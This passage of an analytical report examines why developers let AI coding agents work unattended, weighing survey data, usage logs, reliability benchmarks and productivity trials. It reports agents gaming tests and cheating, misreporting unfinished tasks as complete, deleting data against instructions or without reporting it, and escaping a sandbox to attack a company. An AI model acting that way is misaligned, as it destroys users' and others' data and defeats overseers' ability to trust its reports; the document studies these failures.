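However, the activity mattered much less than the developer. Consistent differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while average differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and personal choices, such as when one developer trusts agents with tests and another trusts them with documentation. If developers had agreed on which work agents do reliably, the activities should have differed more. Wu and colleagues suggest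 that habit and convenience may outweigh the stakes of each task. They also point out that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. Such a setting would reduce the differences in autonomy between tasks, no matter who chose it.

The survey also compared how developers review the code an agent writes with how they review the actions it asks to take. Those actions can do harm that never appears in the code, for instance when an agent reads a file of passwords. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

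The 61% may overstate the problem, because one type of action was enough for a developer to be counted. The most common was access to the internet and connected tools, which 36% of all respondents often approved without close review. For secrets and other sensitive files, the figure was 21%. Quick approval can also be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless. Still, the result shows that careful code review is poor evidence of careful supervision in general. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list an agent's changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look.

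Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, were less careful than the other respondents about six of the seven types of action.

### Does knowing about incidents make developers more careful?

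Almost three-quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If news of failures made people more cautious, we would expect the opposite.

Heavy use of agents is one possible cause of this correlation, because people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and get tired of prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and the odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the informed group. But the uninformed group had only 46 people, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.32 to 5.78. They also did not adjust for differences such as workload and the number of prompts a person sees.

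Causation could also run the other way, since developers who approve actions carelessly may learn about incidents by having one. Or the informed developers may have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent. In the whole sample, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed, and Anthropic's session data show that experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt more. Finally, the result could reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. It held when the researchers excluded respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

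The survey shows that many developers who know the risks approve actions without looking closely, so users' ignorance of failures can't fully explain unattended use. The survey can't rule out that news of incidents makes developers more careful, because the informed developers might have been even more careless before they heard. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an incident, or show incident reports to a randomly chosen half of them.

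Hearing about somebody else's failure may also matter less than suffering one, and the question about awareness didn't separate the two.

### What would earn agents more autonomy?

Wu and colleagues also asked developers an open-ended question about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability. But 59% mentioned at least one of three other things: visibility into what the agent does and why (35%), limits on what it may do (34%), and ways to undo or contain its mistakes (19%).

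At least 44 answers named both reliability and one of visibility, limits or reversibility, because the two groups add up to 219, which is 44 more than the number of answers. No more than 60 answers, or about a third, could have asked for visibility, limits or reversibility without mentioning reliability. Many developers who want better controls therefore also want a more reliable agent, and don't regard the controls as a substitute for one.

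Taken at face value, this is the best survey evidence for the reliability explanation. But the category is broad. It includes getting the work right, remembering the project's context and fitting changes to the existing code, and an agent that did these things better would save its user time as well as make fewer errors. Developers also wanted reliability in general. Ninety people answered both this question and another about the one thing they would fix or add, and reliability came up in 64% of their answers about autonomy and 61% of their answers to the other question. Limits came up in 32% and 12%, and visibility in 28% and 14%. Developers seem to have particular requirements for letting an agent act alone, though part of the gap may be because the second question asked for a single change.

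Under the break-even rule, reliability, limits and reversibility all reduce the need for supervision, but visibility is a reason to check more, because it makes checking easier and more effective. A developer who asks for a readable log of an agent's actions may want to stop approving each step, but evidently still plans to check what the agent did.

Respondents gave agents considerable autonomy without all this. Four in ten often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, yet 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They based these decisions on usefulness, knowing the risk of errors. Still, developers who more often received plausible but incorrect output were less likely to think agents were worth their cost. The correlation was weak (−0.26), but it suggests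 that reliability can influence behavior by changing how useful an agent seems.

### Rules of thumb for checking

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers oversaw an agent by restricting it before giving it a task, planning the work with it, occasionally monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing the result.

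The developers rarely monitored their agents, and most never read an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Developers who noticed a problem often found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway.

They spent much more effort on the finished work, but relied on four shortcuts:

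- If the plan looks good, the work that follows it is probably good. This saves reading the code, but agents don't always follow their plans.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct. Several participants pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one wanted people to review every test and take full responsibility for it.
- A quick look at the files, the summary or the agent's explanation will reveal any serious problem. One participant scanned the names and inputs of functions for anything that didn't belong.
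- When the subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate.

The first three shortcuts fit the survey answer that trust depends on easy verification, because what people can easily verify is often a substitute for the work itself. The fourth contradicts it, because developers trust the agent when they are least able to check it, as the operators in the pasteurisation experiments did with a poor controller. The developer in the Go example did review the code, so neither a survey nor a usage record would have shown a lack of oversight.

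Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard the shortcuts as laziness, since reading everything would use up the time an agent saves. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter. Another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how it worked. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is, because there were few participants and most came from one well-funded company. The agents of mid-2025 also handled shorter tasks than today's.

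### Why do surveys and usage records disagree?

In the surveys, most developers say they keep a person involved. In the usage records, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode. Both can be true, partly because the surveys count people while the usage records mostly count sessions.

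Suppose that 63 of 100 developers never let an agent finish alone and run five sessions a week each, while the other 37 sometimes do and run 20 each. The 37 produce 740 of the 1,055 sessions, or 70%. If they start just over a third of their sessions in bypass mode and the 63 never use it, bypass mode accounts for a quarter of all sessions. The session counts are invented, but the direction of the difference is realistic, since both surveys and telemetry suggest that people with more experience of AI allow it more autonomy. The records give heavy users more weight, so they show how agents mostly run, while the surveys are a better guide to how many developers have accepted unattended use.

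The two sources also measure different things. A developer who turns off every prompt and then reviews the finished code can truthfully tell Stack Overflow that agents never complete tasks without human intervention. Like Holloran, this developer is at level 3 on the autonomy scale, so the 74% of Microsoft answers at or below that level aren't evidence that developers want to watch agents work.

The surveys and records also cover different populations. Stack Overflow's general surveys include people who don't use agents, whereas Anthropic's records cover only users of its own product. The surveys are older than some of the records. DORA's survey responses date from mid-2025, nearly a year before Anthropic's figures on bypass mode.

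People also describe their rules more accurately than their habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. At least 55 of the 203 respondents must have done both, so they often don't carry out their own policy of human approval. Telemetry would still record each prompt they approved without close review as a manual approval.

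## Has unattended use risen in step with measured reliability?

Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues what would make them grant agents more autonomy, two-thirds mentioned reliability. If reliability determines how much autonomy developers actually grant, autonomy should have grown as agents made fewer errors, and it should be greatest for the models and tasks with the fewest errors. But researchers measure agents' errors in several ways, and these measures give different estimates of how much agents have improved.

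### What a single success rate leaves out

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may complete the same four tasks out of five every time and always fail the fifth, or it may complete each task 80% of the time. The difference matters to someone who schedules the same jobs every night. The first agent's user soon learns which job to take away from it. The second agent gets any given job right five nights in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and its user never knows which morning's work to check. The success rate also doesn't distinguish between a failed run that leaves a report half-finished and one that leaves a database empty.

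Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties separately in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. Each model tried each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. A language model judged safety by looking for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and grading how serious each one was. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations. An agent that commits the mildest violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the most serious (severity 1) in 1% of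 tasks.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate much more closely. On GAIA, however, it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it became worse. The newest models also broke far fewer rules.

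Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged behind capability. Part of the lag comes from their definition of reliability, which deliberately excludes average success. Under their formula for outcome consistency, an agent whose success rate on each task rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 both times, although it now makes a ninth as many errors. Those errors matter to a person deciding whether to watch the agent. The overall score also omits safety, where recent models improved most. So agents now fail less often and do less harm, but it is still hard to predict which run will fail. Neither test is mainly about programming, the work that people most often leave to agents, so the pattern there may differ.

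### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete five-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do each task to establish how long it takes them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

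A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) reported from METR's evaluation that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The model before it, o3, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. GPT-5 therefore improved on o3's 50% horizon by about half and on its 80% horizon by a quarter.

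Someone who leaves an agent alone may want better odds than four in five. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. If the same curve holds further down, GPT-5 reached 95% success only on tasks of under four minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. These figures show the shape of the curve and are not measurements. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks of 30. In that range, a slightly stricter standard of success can shorten the horizon enormously.

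Later models have much longer horizons, but METR can measure them less precisely.

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes, on an older set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

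Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she attributes the wide interval to a set of tasks that the best models could already do nearly all of. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software, in a report that OpenAI had to approve before publication. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, counting it as success gives over 270 hours. R&D World reported that dropping those runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and that METR regards none of the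 three estimates as robust. For unattended use, the gap between 11 and 270 hours matters more than either number, because a user who checks only whether the tests pass will see something like the 270-hour agent when examining the work would reveal the 11-hour one.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, and success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours.

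METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, which seems to contradict the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found. Both can be right, because an agent may reach 80% success on increasingly long tasks and still give different results when it repeats the same task.

The trend in time horizons is also more robust than the individual estimates. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Comparing growth in autonomy with growth in horizons is therefore safer than comparing their absolute lengths.

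### How well do agents do on real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, which most jobs lack. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

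The agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, but it still fails on most projects. At 2.5%, using the agent unchecked breaks even only if a success brings in 39 times what a failure costs. At 41.3%, a success needs to bring in only 1.4 times as much. Many more jobs meet that lower threshold, so unattended use could have spread widely among people who expect the agent to fail more often than not.

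Results from other tests on real work are worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of fast AI progress, and research inside an AI company is probably harder than most work people give to agents. Even so, on these figures, a developer who left agents alone for as long as benchmark scores seem to justify would be disappointed.

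### How often do agents cheat?

An agent that cheats does more damage to unattended use than one that gives up, because the user may not find out. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

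| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise because they are averages over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. That is too wide to rank the leaders confidently, but it can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

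Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent has an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 runs. Everyday rates are presumably lower, since most jobs offer less opportunity to cheat than a test built to detect it. But detection can miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also counts cheating with an automated monitor and treats its results as lower bounds for that reason.

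The same model can also cheat far more in one setting than in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents that hadn't yet seen anyone else's work cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

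In an overnight team like Blahunka's, agents build on one another's work and other agents approve it. This setup is closer to Vaid's experiments than to Gray Swan's, so a low score for a model working alone is a weak reason to leave a group of agents unattended.

### Did autonomy grow when agents improved?

From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code roughly doubled in length. METR's time horizons would have grown about as much over that period, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is the best match between autonomy and measured progress, although the turns lengthened smoothly and did not jump with each new model.

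The match didn't last. Between January and September 2026, METR's horizons should have grown more than fourfold, but the longest turns in the Stanford logs fluctuated without rising steadily. This doesn't mean people lost confidence, since a faster agent can do a larger job in a turn of the same length.

The size of the tasks people delegate is a better comparison. The share of Codex users on personal plans who asked for at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would complete an eight-hour task about 57% of the time and reach 80% success only on tasks of about two hours. So about a quarter of these users had asked for at least one job that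 even a newer model would often fail.

This favors perceived usefulness over reliability as the explanation for unattended use. Users who needed few errors would have delegated only much shorter jobs, but users who could discard a bad result had reason to try longer ones. Delegating those longer jobs still depended on agents becoming more capable, because a job that never succeeds isn't worth delegating, however many errors a user tolerates.

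The reliability scores from Rabanser and colleagues barely moved over the same period, but this is weaker evidence against the reliability explanation than it looks, because users may have responded to improvements in the success rate and the number of broken rules. Gray Swan's results suggest that rule-breaking can change quickly, since Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If reliability determines how much autonomy people give agents, users should have auto-approved more after switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published figures on permission settings don't separate the models, so they can't show whether this happened.

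### Do people watch the models that cheat less often less closely?

Comparing models would require each one's auto-approval rate, price, speed and capability, which the usage records don't provide. Anthropic's and Jellyfish Research's figures cover Claude Code, and Johnston and colleagues' cover Codex, so a difference between them could come from the product, the customers or the model. Market share wouldn't help much either, because it shows which tool people choose, not whether they watch it.

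The models that cheat least also tend to be the most capable. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also lead on most other measures, so a preference for them could reflect either their reliability or their perceived usefulness. Users had no ranking of cheating rates until December and could judge a model only by what they noticed.

Some pairs of models would be more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cheating rate, but Fable completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. If people leave Fable unattended more often, the reason could be its higher success rate but not a difference in cheating. Comparing small models with large ones would also help. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often behave at least as consistently as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has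 more ways to solve a problem. A user who cared most about consistency would leave the small model unattended and watch the large one. If a study found this pattern, it would be surprising and strong evidence for the reliability explanation.

### Are errors rarer where people grant more autonomy, or only cheaper?

Agents make the fewest errors in much the same work where errors are easiest to find. METR scores its tasks automatically, and its researchers found that agents did substantially worse when graded on the whole result. Good tests give the agent a clear target and the user a quick way to check the work. Developers who let agents write tests unsupervised but keep them away from production systems may be responding to the agents' greater reliability on such work or to the ease of checking it.

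Documentation is a rare case where no test can tell whether an explanation is right, but a poor sentence seldom does much harm. Just over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave agents a good deal of independence with it, which suggests that people will delegate work they can't test if errors do little harm. The Microsoft developers, however, put documentation among the tasks where they mostly wanted suggestions.

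Agents fail more often on longer and more complex tasks, so the reliability explanation predicts that people will be more involved in those tasks. On Anthropic's API, however, people were involved in a smaller share of the actions for complex goals than for simple ones. In Claude Code, people did interrupt more often when the task was harder. The API figure may partly reflect how customers build their products, in which case it would be weak evidence of how people judge errors.

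Autonomy differed far more between Wu and colleagues' respondents than between activities, so neither how often errors occur nor how serious they are can explain much of the variation. To find out whether frequency or seriousness matters more, researchers would need the failure rate, the harm a failure causes and the permission setting for the same tasks. The surveys record only how much autonomy people grant, and the reliability tests record only failures.

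### What happened after agents destroyed data?

The best-known case is still Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite an explicit instruction not to make changes. The agents that emptied Summer Yue's inbox also broke an explicit instruction, after they had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. A user who relied on past reliability would have had good reason to leave Yue's agents unattended.

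Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from GitHub, Hacker News and other public sites. A language model labeled 622 of them (17.2%) as involving destructive actions. Of all 3,607 complaints, it rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and almost 79% as negligible or minor. This fits the claim in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that most failures are benign and a few catastrophic. But nobody has verified the complaints, people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file, and the collection can't give a failure rate without a count of all agent runs.

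None of these accounts measures whether people used agents differently afterwards. Agent use kept growing in Stack Overflow's surveys after the Replit case, but the incident may still have had an effect. Use might have grown faster without it, and the people who heard about it may not be the ones who took up agents. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without a close look. That could reflect the habits of people who follow such news, the effect of the news itself, or both.

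A later incident would suit a proper test because its dates are known and it was widely visible. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Researchers could use the Stanford logs, which run from January to September, to compare how often each developer interrupted or corrected agents before and after that week.

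Even this would show only how people react to someone else's loss. The most useful records of how they react to their own belong to the vendors, who can see which accounts restored a backup or reversed an agent's deletion and whether those accounts then turned the permission prompts back on.

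## Does the usefulness that users perceive match the value delivered?

People who keep giving agents long jobs that often fail must believe the successes are worth the failures. Davis's acceptance model predicts use from that belief, whether or not the belief is correct. If users overestimate how much agents help them, unattended use can spread further than its benefits justify.

Perceived usefulness can differ from both output volume and delivered value. Output volume is a count of what agents produce, such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. Delivered value is the measured benefit of the work after subtracting the effort of checking and repairing it. Blahunka's overnight run had an output of eleven features, but their delivered value depends on whether anyone uses them and how much repair they need, which nobody could know by morning.

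Users can see the result of a successful run as soon as it ends, while the problems caused by a failed one may come later and affect someone else. A colleague may spend an extra half hour reviewing the code. If the reviewer misses the fault, an operator may have to deal with an outage a month later and never connect it to the agent. Even the time saved is hard to judge, because users can only guess how long a task would have taken without the agent.

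### METR's trial of 2025

An experiment can supply the missing comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

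The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning experts predicted larger savings than the developers did.

The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task. The developers could say how long they had worked, but evidently couldn't tell from experience that AI was slowing them down. The trial also came closer to measuring delivered value than a count of pull requests would, because the developers chose the tasks before random assignment and the measured time included making the changes reviewers asked for.

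The result is outdated as an estimate of speed because the models are long out of date. Becker and colleagues also warned that developers who know a mature project well may gain less than others. The gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what was measured is more relevant today, though it comes from only 16 people, who mostly worked alongside the AI instead of leaving it to work unattended.

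### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both results are consistent with no effect.

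The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Leaving out such tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and a ninth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. A trial of only the first eight would show a 4% saving, but across all nine AI saves 18.6 of 36 hours, or 52%. The actual bias is probably much smaller, since METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks.

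METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks developers using AI were probably faster in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The refusals show how useful developers believed AI was, since some gave up paid work over it. But the developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

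### The best current estimates

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's newest trial, a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Better models seem to help more on a well-defined task, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much faster either group was than people working by hand.

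The most recent figures comparing work with and without AI are people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) explains why speed and value can differ so much. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces four of each.

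With AI, the old day's work would take the engineer 4.8 hours, a productivity gain of 67%. The engineer seems three times as productive when judged by the new day's work, which would have taken 24 hours without AI. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 124%. The threefold figure is too high because it counts some pull requests at the full time they would have taken without AI, even though the engineer wouldn't have thought them worth that much time. METR calls tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quicker "Cadillac tasks". Unattended agents are likely to do many of these, since starting another run takes little effort.

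Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

The evidence suggests that AI now speeds up many developers, and that the value of their work has risen less than their reported speed. It doesn't give a reliable figure for either.

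### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task without oversight. Together, they increased output far more at the beginning of the production process than at the end.

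| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work needed at each later stage. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next, and the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what this means, let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both relative to their starting levels. If they have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

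((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Released software still has little value if nobody uses it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

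In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern among 718 firms that use Jellyfish's analytics. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased pull requests by 23%, but completed work items, which firms count once the code is in use, did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The items didn't seem to have become larger either. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the code needed revision, so some of the time developers saved became work for their colleagues.

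### Faster delivery, more failures

DORA's surveys measure throughput (how quickly and how often a team releases changes) and instability (how often a release needs an urgent fix or leads to unplanned repairs). In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability, although respondents felt more productive.

By 2025 the throughput result had reversed, and DORA found that greater AI adoption went with higher throughput and individual effectiveness, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. These are associations in survey answers, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. But if developers feel more effective while their team's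 releases fail more often, that feeling is a poor guide to the value delivered.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a model from DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI, in which the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. A team that also went from 100 releases to 125 would have 7.5 failures instead of 5, or 50% more. The article also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. Both can be true of the same teams only if their pull requests fell by more than half, so the figures probably come from different samples or kinds of average.

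Other data from 2026 also show more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, an analytics company. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. NetForemost, a software company, reports from the same records that median review time rose by 441% where AI adoption was high, and that 31% more pull requests were merged without human review. If the total number of pull requests rose by about a quarter, the unreviewed share hardly changed. The rise in review time may include time spent waiting for a reviewer.

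The effect on failures varies between companies. DX's *AI in engineering*, which covers data from the second quarter of 2026, reports that failure rates have become more volatile but haven't moved in one direction. At the worst-affected companies, they rose by around three percentage points; the industry benchmark for the failure rate is 4%. Developers found code easier to change but were less confident that their changes wouldn't break something. DX and Faros AI both sell tools for measuring developers' productivity, so they benefit when managers worry about it. None of these sources compares AI-written and human-written code within the same project, so they can't show that AI-written code itself fails more often.

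### Anthropic's 25% figure

Anthropic reported that auto-mode users on team and enterprise plans produced roughly 25% more pull requests, and presented this as evidence that fewer interruptions increase output. It gave no method, time period or description of the comparison group.

These users had chosen auto mode, and the busiest developers had the most to gain from it. Suppose half of developers open 11 pull requests a month and the other half open 7. If three-quarters of the busier half and one-quarter of the other half turn on auto mode, its users average 10 pull requests and everyone else averages 8. Auto mode users would then open 25% more pull requests even if auto mode had no effect.

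Comparing the same people before and after they switched would remove this problem but add another, because output was rising anyway. DX reports that pull requests rose about 25% across its customers, whatever permission mode they used. In August, Anthropic changed the default for team plans but not for enterprise customers, which made a better comparison possible. If pull requests then rose faster on team plans than on enterprise plans, auto mode would be a more likely cause.

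Even a causal estimate would measure output, not value. Chen and Stratton found an increase in pull requests that was almost as large, but they could not detect a rise in completed work. Pull requests also differ in size. DX found that the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines, so 25% more pull requests means more than twice as many lines to review.

Suppose a team's 100 pull requests are worth $200 each and cost $50 each to review, and 5% cause a failure that costs $500. The team delivers $12,500 in value. If it produces 125 pull requests and the failure rate rises to 6%, the value rises 20% to $15,000. But if each review also costs $75 because the changes are larger, the value is $11,875, which is 5% less than the original despite 25% more output.

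### What these measurements miss

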